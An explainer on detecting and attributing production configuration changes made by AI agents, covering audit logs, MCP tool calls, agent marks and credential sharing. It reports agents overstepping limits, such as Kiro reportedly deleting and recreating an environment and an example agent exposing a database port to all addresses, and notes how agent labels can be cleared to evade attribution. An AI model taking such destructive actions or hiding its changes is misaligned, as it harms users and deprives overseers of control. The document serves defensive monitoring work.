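# Detecting and Attributing Configuration Changes Made by AI Agents in Production

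## How a configuration change reaches production and where an AI agent comes in

A configuration change alters the settings that govern how a running system behaves, such as permissions, network rules, deployment settings or alert rules. "Production" refers to the live systems that users or operations depend on, as opposed to test copies. Changing a setting in production requires no new code and can take effect within seconds. One altered line can cut customers off from a service or expose a private database to the internet.

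Until recently people made these changes by hand or through scripts they had written, but AI agents now make some of them. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model call tools and act on the results. Companies connect agents to cloud accounts, code repositories and databases so that the agents can repair faults, deploy programs and set up servers. An agent often uses the login of the engineer who started it, so the platform logs the change under the engineer's name. If a service later fails, someone has to find out which setting changed and whether the engineer or the agent changed it. Detection means noticing the change, ideally while there is still time to undo it. Attribution means determining which agent, person or ordinary program made it.

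### Control planes, credentials and principals

A cloud platform has a control plane and a data plane. According to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud, the control plane is the set of interfaces through which customers create, read, update, delete and list resources. Launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, but the running server belongs to the data plane, as does fetching a file from storage.

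Most configuration changes in a cloud are therefore requests to the control plane, where the platform can log them. But a database keeps its own list of users and permissions, and a program logged in to the database can change that list without going through the control plane.

Each request to the control plane includes credentials (a password, an access key or a temporary token). The platform matches the credentials to a principal, the account or role under which it authenticates and logs the request. It then decides whether that principal may make the request. In AWS, Identity and Access Management (IAM) makes this decision. IAM allows a request only if a policy permits it and no policy explicitly forbids it.

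AWS's *How IAM works* lists what a request contains: the action, the resource, the principal, data about the resource, and data about the sender's environment. The last of these includes the time, the network address and the user agent, a short text that identifies the calling program. Nothing on the list describes how the sender came to make the request. An engineer typing a command and an agent running the same command on the engineer's laptop can send identical fields, which is the main reason agents' requests so often appear in logs under a person's name.

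### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between the application and the model. The application tells the model which operations are available and what inputs they take, and the model outputs a structured request for one of them. The application's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model can then request another operation. A tool call is one such request to run a command, call an interface or edit a file.

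When an AI agent makes a configuration change, the model selects the operation and fills in the details. Ordinary software then executes the operation with whatever credentials it holds, and the control plane interacts only with that software.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside systems. A host program runs the agent and holds the conversation. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and the servers offer the tools. To use a tool, the client sends the server a "tools/call" message with the tool's name and arguments. The MCP rules for tools describe them as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. They also recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call and that clients log tool use for audit. Both are only recommendations,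 so an MCP tool call is not evidence that anyone looked at it beforehand.

The design also limits what a server's operator can know, because the full conversation stays with the host and the server receives only the context it needs for its task. A server's log can show that an agent asked to open a port, but the engineer's original request remains with the host. Calls also became harder to group in the July 2026 release, which removed the protocol's session header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now sent independently and carries the name and version of the client program. A developer who wants to link several calls has to build that in, for example by having one tool return an identifier that the model passes to the next.

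The protocol is very widely used. Its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits, but automated builds download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many agents are running. A more concrete figure comes from Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software. He said with the same release that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries Honeycomb receives each month, though these queries only read data.

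### One open port, four routes

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a reporting tool cannot connect to a production database. The agent discovers that a firewall is blocking the connection and opens the database's port. On AWS the firewall is a "security group", a set of rules about which traffic may reach a group of servers, and the change takes one command:

```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
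    --group-id sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680 \
    --protocol tcp --port 5432 \
    --cidr 0.0.0.0/0
```

Port 5432 is the usual port for PostgreSQL, a common database program. The last line sets which addresses may connect, and 0.0.0.0/0 means every IPv4 address. If the agent had put the reporting tool's own address there, followed by /32, the rule would have admitted only one machine. According to AWS's manual page for this command, *authorize-security-group-ingress*, the response gives the new rule's identifier, port and address range. AWS then applies the rule to the servers "as quickly as possible", perhaps after a small delay. If the database server also has a public address, anyone can now try to log in.

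The agent could have brought about the same rule in four ways, which leave different traces.

An AI agent can make a configuration change through an MCP server that the platform runs. AWS (2026) made its own MCP server generally available on May 6, 2026. According to the launch post, the server's call_aws tool can carry out any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's existing credentials. To change a firewall, the agent emits a tool call that names the operation, and a small proxy program on the engineer's machine passes it on using the engineer's local AWS credentials. As AWS explained in a post on permissions, the server authenticates the request, adds two fields showing that it came through an MCP server, and forwards it to the service that controls the firewall, which checks it against the engineer's ordinary permissions. The principal is still the engineer's role. The added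 fields are an agent mark, a sign in the request or its log record that the request came from or through an AI agent.

Tool calls and control-plane requests do not always match one to one on this route. The same server has a run_script tool that lets an agent write a short Python program to make several AWS requests in a row. One tool call can open a port, change a permission and restart a service.

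**By a shell command.** Coding agents such as AWS's Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run terminal commands, including the one above. In its guidance on securing agent access, AWS warns that these requests go directly to the platform under the developer's existing credentials, so they lack the fields that an MCP server would add. A policy that stops an agent from deleting files through the MCP server does not stop it from deleting them with a terminal command. AWS recommends routing agents through MCP servers where possible, but it wrote in its launch post for the MCP server that agents setting up infrastructure tend to use the command line. This suggests that the shell route is common, though AWS gave no figures and was promoting an alternative.

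**The agent can make the change through a pull request.** Many organizations keep their firewall rules in text files alongside their program code. The agent adds the line for port 5432 to the file and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the shared copy. Once someone merges it, a deployment pipeline (a program that applies approved files to production) sends the request to the control plane under the pipeline's own role, so the control plane records the pipeline as the source of the change. Evidence of the agent's part is in the code repository, but the edit there may well carry the engineer's name, because the agent was using the engineer's settings there too. Hours or days can pass between the agent's edit and the port opening. This is the only route with a natural place for a second person to review the change, provided the organization requires a review and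 does not let the agent merge its own work.

**An agent can change a configuration by triggering other code.** Alchemy's *AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress*, a documentation page for a cloud programming tool, describes a "classic" Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand) that opens a port for an operator's current address. If an agent finds and calls such a function, the function adds the firewall rule under its own role, and the record of the change lists that role as the principal. The agent needs permission to start the function but none over the firewall, so a list of who may edit firewall rules would not include it. An agent might also trigger code less directly, by uploading a file that sets off a program or editing a job that runs at midnight.

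### Three questions for the records

Whichever route the change took, an investigator needs the records to settle three questions: what changed, what made the change, and on whose authority.

The control plane's own log provides much of the information needed to detect a change. In the example, it can show that a new rule opened port 5432 to every address, which security group the rule applied to, and when it was added. Attributing the change is harder, and how hard depends on the route it took. With a shell command or an MCP tool call, the principal leads to the engineer, and the investigator has to work out whether the engineer or the agent was acting. With a pull request or a triggered function, the principal leads to a program that worked as its owners intended, and both the agent and the engineer are at least one step earlier in the chain.

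Authority is the least settled of the three, because the word covers both permission and instruction. The engineer's role had permission to edit the firewall. The engineer's instruction was to get a connection working, and the engineer may or may not have approved the command that exposed the database. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that failures arise in the gap between the two. People authorize tasks in everyday language, systems grant permission one operation at a time, and the harm comes from the combined outcome of many operations. In Huang's illustration, an approval record might hold 47 separate consents without showing what they would lead to together.

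Deciding whether an engineer authorized an agent's change requires knowing what the agent was instructed to do, and the control plane never received that instruction. This is so even if one argues that an engineer who gives an agent broad permissions and a vague task has authorized whatever follows. Huang partly supports this view, holding that an instruction with no specified outcome grants a license and that the dispute is then about who bears responsibility.

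### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

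Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It described the event as extremely limited, with no customer inquiries, and argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

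The newspaper also reported a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*), so the dispute was partly about which division was involved.

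The two accounts of the December interruption are closer than their tone suggests. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. Amazon's statement that an engineer had overly broad permissions is consistent with an agent acting under those permissions. Amazon also listed mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. It would have had little reason to add this requirement if it already existed, though listing it does not amount to admitting that nobody reviewed the change.

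Whether to blame the permissions or the agent remains in dispute, but AWS's own security guidance suggests that both may have contributed. In it, AWS warns customers that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because human judgment serves as the safeguard, and that an agent with the same credentials operates at machine speed without that judgment. On that reading, the engineer's role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. A log entry showing that the role deleted the environment would be consistent with either explanation. Distinguishing between them would require the engineer's instruction, the agent's tool calls and a record of any confirmation. Amazon has said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action, but has not stated whether the engineer had kept that default or had confirmed the deletion.

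A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over failures at Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". It also cited CNBC's report that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools in any way, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

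## What ordinary audit logs record and why they often name a person

An audit log is a platform's record of who requested which operation, when, and with what result. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, is active as soon as a customer opens an account. According to AWS, customers can search the past 90 days of control-plane activity without setting anything up. So when the agent opens port 5432, CloudTrail records the new firewall rule even if the company has never configured logging. On the shell and MCP routes, however, the record lists the engineer's role as the principal.

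### One CloudTrail record, field by field

AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to track security group and resource changes* includes a sample record of the same operation, in which a session named Bob opens port 998 to a single address. The version below uses the details of the database example and omits the less informative fields.

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/Developer/engineer",
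    "sessionContext": { "attributes": {
      "creationDate": "2026-11-12T13:02:10Z",
      "mfaAuthenticated": "true" } }
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-11-12T14:27:45Z",
  "eventSource": "ec2.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.64",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.13.5 ... command/ec2.authorize-security-group-ingress",
  "requestParameters": {
    "groupId": "sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680",
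    "ipPermissions": { "items": [ {
      "ipProtocol": "tcp", "fromPort": 5432, "toPort": 5432,
      "ipRanges": { "items": [ { "cidrIp": "0.0.0.0/0" } ] } } ] }
  },
  "responseElements": { "_return": true }
}
```

The userIdentity block describes the principal. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that the type "AssumedRole" means the request came with temporary credentials, obtained by assuming a role. The word "engineer" at the end of the principal's name is a session name that the sender supplied when assuming the role. Together these fields prove that the sender held valid credentials for the Developer role, but not who or what the sender was.

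A value of "true" in the mfaAuthenticated field suggests that a person signed in, since multi-factor authentication usually involves a code from a phone or a touch on a security key, but not that the person performed the logged action. AWS notes that when a user signs in this way and then assumes a role, CloudTrail records "true" for the actions performed under the role. In the record above, the credentials were 85 minutes old, so the engineer could have entered the code and been away from the computer when the port opened.

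The eventSource and eventName fields identify the service and the operation. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, eventName is the requested action, so the log also includes refused requests, with an error code. This record has no error code and its response is "true", so the change went through.

The requestParameters field is the most useful one for detecting a dangerous change because it holds the new rule. But it contains only what the sender asked to add, so an investigator can't tell from it which rules the group had before, or whether an older rule had already exposed the database.

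The eventTime field records when AWS completed the request, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it, so a wrong clock on the engineer's laptop doesn't affect it. In AWS's samples, the time is precise only to the second. If an agent's script makes several requests within one second, their order may be unclear, since CloudTrail's log files don't list events in any particular order either.

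The remaining fields are the source address and the user agent. The address shows where the request came from, which may be the laptop or an office router that hundreds of people share. The user agent can be more detailed. A sample in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes the exact subcommand that the user ran. But the sender supplies this text, and AWS warns that unauthorized parties can put any value in it. An agent that isn't trying to hide would leave the text unchanged, but the text would still be the same as if the engineer had typed the command.

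These fields are much better at exposing intruders than agents. Intruders tend to work from somewhere else and with different tools, while an agent that an engineer started runs on the engineer's own laptop and network and uses the same copy of the AWS command-line program. In AWS's worked example of a break-in, an intruder used a server's role to try to create a user called "adm1n". The attempt failed, and six minutes later the intruder signed in to the web console without a second factor, from an address that AWS treats as attribution data.

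### Kubernetes and Google Cloud

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, handles changes through a central API server that can write an audit event for each request. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the server logs nothing until an operator gives it a policy file. At the "Metadata" level, it then records the user, the time and the resource but not the content of the request, so an investigator can see that the engineer changed a network rule but not how. Higher levels add the content, but many edits arrive as patches that hold only new values. Kubernetes' own example sets a job's parallelism to 0 without showing the earlier number. The server can also lose events when it forwards them to an outside system in batches, because it drops any that overflow its buffer.

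Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* states that the user agent is reported by the client and "must not be trusted", and that the client can set every listed source address except the last. The format has separate fields for the authenticated user and for a user whom the sender is impersonating. One event could therefore name both an agent and a person, provided the agent has its own identity.

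Google Cloud's *AuditLog* format has a field for a resource's state before a successful change, and CloudTrail has no such field. It can also hold an identifier for the application acting on the user's behalf. That identifier distinguishes an agent registered as an application from the engineer's other tools, but an agent that runs Google's ordinary command-line program will appear as that program. Google has added a field for information about callers that are agents, but its documentation lists no subfields.

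### Borrowed credentials

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that companies have spent three decades designing for two kinds of principal, people and services. People join a company and stay for years. Services are set up once and run for months, and anyone can list what they may do by reading their code. An agent fits neither pattern. It may exist for a single task, its model chooses actions as it goes, and anyone who can call an interface can create one. Companies often work around this by lending the agent a person's credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that every downstream log then shows the agent's action exactly as it would show the person's.

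The claim is right about the principal, although "every" is a little too strong because AWS's MCP server adds its own fields to a request. The word "downstream" is important because alerting tools, incident tickets and compliance reports commonly copy the principal from the audit log. An investigator may find the engineer's name in four places and mistake one fact about a credential for four pieces of evidence.

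Their proposed remedy has five parts: discovering which agents exist, proving each one's identity, deciding whether to allow actions before they take effect, keeping a record that outsiders can verify, and checking the agent's components. They argue that no part can replace another. Discovery comes first because identity checks and logs work only when an agent identifies itself, which an agent using the engineer's login never does.

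Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds such a system. The system runs in a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes. They also admit that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Their diagnosis is better supported than their remedy, because anyone can check it against the fields of a CloudTrail record.

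Another complaint about ordinary logs is that the party whose behavior is in question writes, stores and displays them. This applies less to most CloudTrail customers, since AWS is not a party to a dispute between an engineer and an employer. It does apply to the Cost Explorer interruption, where Amazon ran the agent, kept the logs and gave the public explanation.

Developers often lend an agent their credentials without deciding to. Imperva's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code* describes how this happens when developers use Claude through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The developer puts AWS keys in a settings file so that Claude Code can call the model. Claude Code loads the keys as environment variables, which are named values that a running program holds, and Anthropic confirms in its documentation that the tool writes these settings into its environment. On Unix-like systems,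 a program passes its environment on to the programs it starts. For Claude Code, these include shell commands, scripts that run at set moments and local MCP servers, according to Anthropic. Any AWS command among them then authenticates as the developer, with every permission the keys carry, so a developer who meant only to give the agent access to a model can also give it control of the firewall.

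Imperva, a security company, lists some ordinary ways this can go wrong. A developer working on a test system may approve a deletion without noticing that the keys belong to production, because the approval prompt shows the command but not the account. A team leader may paste one set of keys into a wiki for everyone's agents to use, and CloudTrail then can't distinguish the developers from one another or from the agents. Imperva also warns that a compromised MCP server could use the inherited keys without the model requesting it. So even when only Claude Code uses a set of keys, the model may not have chosen a change made with them.

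Other coding agents can limit the sharing. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's Codex CLI that controls which environment variables reach the programs it starts, and that can filter out names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. But the AWS command-line program also looks for a credentials file in the user's home directory, so an agent that can read that directory can still act as the engineer. Imperva's preferred fix is a Bedrock API key, which does not work for other AWS services. That suits an agent that only writes code, but an agent that repairs cloud networks needs credentials with wider access.

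### What the record leaves out

Even if the record named the right principal, it would lack the engineer's instruction and the agent's reason for choosing 0.0.0.0/0 over a single address. For example, AWS's *Monitoring and observability* states that the reasoning, tool calls and conversations of FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyzes cloud costs, go to an internal journal and not to CloudTrail.

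CloudTrail also doesn't identify the agent's session or mark where a run begins or ends. The creation date and access key ID, which look like session identifiers, link all requests made with the same temporary credentials. In one afternoon, those credentials might cover three agent runs and a dozen commands the engineer typed. A long run might also outlast one set of credentials and continue under the next.

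Adding more of the usual security tools doesn't fill these gaps. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* points out that network monitoring shows an encrypted connection to a model whether the agent is summarizing a file or stealing one. Monitoring software on the laptop shows a program starting a shell, which developer tools do routinely. Kovrr sells risk-management software and has an interest in making this point, but the point follows from where each tool collects its data.

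Without the previous value, an engineer can still remove a rule that someone added, because that requires only the rule itself. But if an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 5, the engineer can't restore the old setting from a log that shows only the 5. AWS directs customers to a separate service, AWS Config, for a resource's history.

### Management events and data events

CloudTrail sorts most activity into management events and data events. Management events are control-plane operations, such as attaching a permission policy to a role or creating a subnet. Data events are operations on or inside a resource, such as writing a stored file, and can be very numerous. According to AWS, CloudTrail logs management events by default but logs data events only when the customer turns them on.

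Opening a port is a management event, so CloudTrail records it by default. But many programs read their settings from a file in S3, AWS's file storage, or from a table in DynamoDB, one of its databases. An agent that edits such a file to switch off a login check has changed the production configuration, but CloudTrail treats the edit as a data event, like any other write to a file, and doesn't record it by default. A permission that the agent grants from inside a database is neither a management event nor a data event.

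The same default can hide an agent's involvement when the agent makes a change by triggering other code. Suppose the agent calls the Lambda function that opens the port. The log records the firewall change as a management event under the function's role and may identify the function. But the call that started the function is a data event, so unless someone had already turned on data events for Lambda, the investigator can trace the change only as far as the function.

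Google Cloud logs configuration changes separately from configuration reads. According to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Admin Activity logs, which customers cannot turn off, record the changes. Data Access logs record reads of both configuration and data, and they also hold records from Google's MCP servers. Because they can grow very large, they are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. An agent diagnosing a blocked connection will usually list the firewall's rules before changing them. By default, AWS records that listing as a management event, while Google Cloud probably doesn't record it at all.

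### Baselines built on human habits

Many monitoring tools learn each principal's usual working hours, connection locations, and request rate, and raise an alert when activity departs from this baseline. This works reasonably well for detecting stolen passwords, since a login from another country at 3 a.m. stands out.

When an agent uses an engineer's account, a tool that compares activity with the engineer's baseline can miss the agent's changes and can also flag its legitimate work. The agent in the example opened the port with one command from the engineer's laptop at about 2:30 p.m., so the time, place and pace were all normal. The same agent repairing servers overnight might make dozens of legitimate requests a minute and set off an alert for each batch. If the team then sets the tool to treat this as normal, the engineer's baseline will cover any hour and almost any speed, which also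 makes it harder to spot a thief using the engineer's password.

A separate baseline for the agent is of limited help. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an agent may last for only one task, which leaves no history to learn from, and that agents are meant to attempt things nobody anticipated. An unfamiliar action is therefore weak evidence of trouble.

Baselines can still catch some unusual activity. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a person reads a refusal and stops, while an agent tends to retry. CloudTrail records refusals, so a burst of "access denied" errors under the engineer's role is worth investigating, whether an agent or an intruder caused it. A role's first change to any firewall is also worth checking. Speed can also help with attribution because nobody types ten different commands in two seconds, though an ordinary script can run them that fast.

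A rule that checks the change is a more dependable way to detect the open port than a model of a person's behavior. Elastic's ready-made rule, *Insecure AWS EC2 VPC Security Group Ingress Rule Added*, searches CloudTrail for successful requests to open a firewall and checks the address range, regardless of who or what sent the request. Elastic warns that false alarms are likely because administrators sometimes have good reasons to open ports this widely. The rule covers common remote-access ports, so a team worried about databases should confirm that its copy includes port 5432.

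### When agents have their own roles

Much of the difficulty comes from agents using people's credentials. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists this among common mistakes, because it makes agents' and people's actions impossible to distinguish in audit logs. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a name that starts with something like "agent-role". The record of the open port would then show that role instead of Developer, and the company could find every other change made under the role with one search of CloudTrail, without needing a new kind of log.

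When AWS's FinOps Agent calls other AWS services, the calls appear under the agent's own role, and AWS tags the session with an identifier for the user who started the work. A standard CloudTrail record can therefore show both the agent and the user.

This is a strong objection to the idea that existing logs are useless for agents. When a company hosts and sets up an agent itself, CloudTrail can mostly show what made a change and partly show on whose authority. This depends on giving each agent a separate role that people can't assume. Agents that share a role are hard to tell apart in the log, and if a person can assume an agent's role, the log will attribute that person's manual changes to the agent. Changes made by coding agents on laptops are harder to attribute because the engineer's credentials are already there for the agent to use. If the engineer starts an agent in a terminal where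 the Developer role is active, the record of the open port will look just like the one above.

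## Fields that mark a request as coming from an agent

The principal is the same whether a request comes from an engineer or from an agent using the engineer's role, so some platforms now add an agent mark to the record. A mark that the platform adds is hard to forge, but anyone can copy or remove one that the agent's program sends. Both kinds are missing when the agent bypasses the software that adds them.

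### AWS's context keys

With each request, IAM receives named values called context keys, which permission policies can test. AWS has two keys for agents, and the MCP servers that AWS runs add both to every request they forward. aws:ViaAWSMCPService has the value "true", and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP contains the server's name, such as aws-mcp.amazonaws.com for the general server or eks-mcp.amazonaws.com for the one that manages Kubernetes clusters. A company can use these keys to let engineers delete stored files but refuse deletions that come through an MCP server under the same role.

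AWS states that callers can't forge these keys, because its own service adds them. The keys prove that a request passed through AWS's MCP server, but not that a model chose it. According to AWS, automated applications can also sign in to the server with the AWS credentials they already have, so a plain script could send the same tool call, as could an engineer who wanted an agent to take the blame. Few people have a reason to do this, so the keys are still strong evidence of an agent.

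The keys exist to help IAM decide whether to allow a request, and CloudTrail records the same fact in different fields. If the record of the open port follows the sample that AWS gives for its MCP server, it will include these lines:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/Developer/engineer",
    "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
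  },
  "eventSource": "ec2.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
  "sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
}
```

The principal is still the engineer's role, but the server's name now fills three fields. In two of them, it replaces the laptop's address and the name of the program that sent the request, both of which an investigator might want.

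The invokedBy field is older than AWS's agent marks and isn't specific to agents. AWS defines it as the name of the AWS service that made the request, which can be a service unrelated to AI, such as the one that adds servers when traffic rises. A search for agents therefore has to look for the names of MCP servers, not just for any value in the field. The list of names also has to be updated, since AWS expects to add more MCP servers.

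AWS's materials are inconsistent about where else the mark appears. *CloudTrail*, an AWS lab exercise for people learning to use the MCP server, places "CalledViaAWSMCP" in a field named additionalEventData, but the sample record in AWS's security guidance has no such field. The reference page for CloudTrail records gives a third location, eventContext, which can hold the context keys themselves. AWS adds eventContext only in a paid type of log storage, and only if the customer has set up that storage to include it. The field is absent from the searchable 90-day history, from log files and from the event stream that many alerting rules read, so a rule that watches that stream for aws:ViaAWSMCPService in eventContext would never fire. The invokedBy field is a safer choice because it appears in AWS's sample records for two different MCP servers.

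According to AWS, a third key with a similar name, aws:IsMcpServiceAction, describes only the call to the MCP server, not the requests that the server makes to other services. It would therefore be absent from the request that changes the firewall.

A policy can also block the wrong requests when a key is missing. In its introduction to the two keys, AWS gives an example rule meant to stop agents from managing Kubernetes clusters through any server except the one built for it. The rule denies a request if aws:CalledViaAWSMCP does not equal that server's name. IAM treats a missing key as "not equal", so the rule would also block an engineer who typed the command by hand. In its security guidance, AWS repeats the example with a second condition, that aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true, which limits the rule to MCP requests.

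### Whether CloudTrail logs these changes by default

In the same guidance, AWS states that requests forwarded by its MCP servers are data events and that customers must turn on data-event logging to capture them. Taken literally, this means that CloudTrail would log the open port by default if the agent had used a shell command, but not if it had used the route that AWS recommends. In *AWS marked the agent traffic*, Pico accepts the statement and concludes that a customer with default settings captures none of the forwarded calls. Pico writes for AgentLair, which sells identity tokens and logging for agents.

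AWS's other documentation suggests that forwarded configuration writes are instead logged as management events. The sample record beside AWS's statement shows an agent reading a file from S3, which CloudTrail treats as a data event no matter who does it. A better test is an operation that is normally a management event. AWS's *Logging Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP calls using Amazon CloudTrail* includes a record of one, in which an MCP server for data-processing work adds steps to a job on a running cluster. The record has the server's name in invokedBy, which shows that the request was forwarded, and its event category is "Management".

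The lab exercise supports the same reading with an operation much closer to the example. In it, the agent calls LookupEvents, which searches CloudTrail's 90-day history of management events. AWS expects the search to find a server launch and the creation of a security group, both made earlier through the MCP server and both carrying the mark. The search would find neither if every forwarded request were a data event. The exercise is weaker evidence than the sample from the data-processing server because it describes an expected result and doesn't reproduce a record.

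The simplest explanation is that CloudTrail classifies a request by its operation, not its route, and that AWS generalized its guidance from an example about file storage. CloudTrail would then log the request to open the port by default, with the mark. However, AWS has not published a record of this exact operation and has left its broader statement in place. A team can check this in its own account by having an agent open a harmless port through the MCP server in a test network, then searching the 90-day history for the request.

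When an agent uses a tool, the AWS MCP Server records the tool call separately from the resulting change. In AWS's sample, the tool-call record has the category "Data", so customers who haven't turned on logging for data events won't have it. The record contains an exact copy of what the agent sent. It also has a field for the sender's address, which the record of the change lacks, and an MCP session identifier, which could link several changes to one run of an agent. However, the sample uses a 2024 version of MCP, and the July 2026 release dropped the protocol's session header, so investigators should check whether their own records still contain a useful session ID.

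AWS's servers differ in how they log tool calls. The data-processing server logs them as management events, which CloudTrail keeps by default, but AWS replaces the tool's arguments, the most informative part of the record, with asterisks. With default settings, customers of the other server have no record of the tool call.

If the agent signs in to the MCP server through a browser using the OAuth standard, an investigator can also link its changes by sign-in session. CloudTrail logs the sign-in, including an identifier for the client program, and AWS includes the session's identifier in the records of later requests. The session identifier can separate an agent's connection from the engineer's other work under the same role. It may not separate two runs of the same agent, because AWS issues renewal tokens that last up to 12 hours and a client can use one sign-in for several tasks.

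### Session tags from self-run servers

Companies can also run MCP servers themselves, and AWS publishes the code for several. These servers don't add the context keys, but their owners can use session tags, which are short labels attached to temporary credentials. The owner changes the server's code so that it assumes a role before each piece of work and supplies a tag such as "AccessType: AI". IAM policies can then check the tag for as long as those credentials last and, for example, deny deletions.

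Whoever assumes the role writes the tags, so their reliability depends on the server's code. AWS warns that customers must trust that nobody has modified the code. That assumption is reasonable for a server on a locked-down machine in a data center, but much weaker on a laptop, where the engineer and possibly the agent can edit the code.

CloudTrail shows the tag in the record of the request to assume the role, but not in the record of the later request that opened the port. AWS suggests matching the two records by session name. AWS's sample code always sets that name to "mcp-server-session", so two agents working at the same time would produce records with the same name. The identifier of the temporary access key links the records more exactly. It appears in the response when the server assumes the role and usually again in each request made with the key, although AWS notes that the field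 can be empty.

If the owner never adds the tagging code, a self-run server uses the credentials that the developer gave it. As with a shell command, nothing in the resulting record marks the request as coming from an agent.

### Text in the user agent

A shell command can carry an agent marker to the control plane only in the user agent. Amazon Q Developer, an AWS coding assistant, adds a marker there when it runs AWS commands. According to AWS News Feed's *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer*, a summary of an AWS post, the assistant's command-line and code-editor versions have different markers. Companies can search CloudTrail for both and write policies that let the assistant read settings but not change them.

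Text is easy to add to the user agent, which makes this mark appealing but also weak. AWS (2026) described a feature that lets companies selling software through its marketplace measure how much AWS usage their products generate. The seller sets one environment variable or adds one setting to a configuration file, and AWS's SDKs then include the seller's product code in every request. A company could try to label its agents the same way, by setting the variable only in the shell that an agent uses.

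The engineer and the agent share the AWS configuration file, so a label placed there could also appear on commands that the engineer types, and the engineer's work would then be misattributed to the agent in the log. An environment variable confined to the agent's shell avoids this, but the agent can clear it with a single command, and a script that starts with a clean environment will lose it by accident.

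The sender controls this text, so a policy that blocks writes from Q Developer guards against mistakes but not against an agent that rewrites its own user agent. The text is still useful for attribution because most agents have no reason to remove it. An investigator who finds a Q Developer marker on the request that opened the port would need a particular reason to suspect that the engineer had added it by hand.

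### Marks outside the cloud platform

When an agent changes a firewall through a pull request, any mark identifying the change as an agent's will be in the system that hosts the code. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields that GitHub adds for large organizations. The `actor_is_agent` field is set to "true", `agent_session_id` links the event to one agent session, and `user` contains the name of the person who started the session. A search for `actor:Copilot`, GitHub's AI assistant, shows agent activity from the past 180 days.

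These fields cover more of what an investigator needs than AWS's keys do, because a single event identifies the agent, the session and the person. But GitHub includes actor_is_agent only in events it already recognizes as an agent's, so the field is never "false", and it includes the session ID only when an event results from an agent session. If a coding agent on a laptop pushes its edit with the engineer's GitHub login, the login doesn't reveal the agent, and GitHub's audit log will most likely show an ordinary action by the engineer.

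GitLab keeps a separate report of events from its agents' sessions. GitLab's *Audit AI events* lists the source of these events as the company's AI Gateway, which carries traffic between its agents and the models. By default, the author of an event is a service account, and additional fields give the ID, name and username of the person who started the session. If the session uses the person's own token instead, the person becomes the author and GitLab omits the additional fields. The event would still appear in the report of agent sessions, but someone who exported the events and looked only at the author would see a person.

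These events are a beta feature, and GitLab doesn't store them unless an owner or security manager turns storage on, although it can still stream them to another system. A company that runs its own AI Gateway must also set the gateway to forward them. For some kinds of session, the events contain the status, timing, model and tool names but no prompts or tool content.

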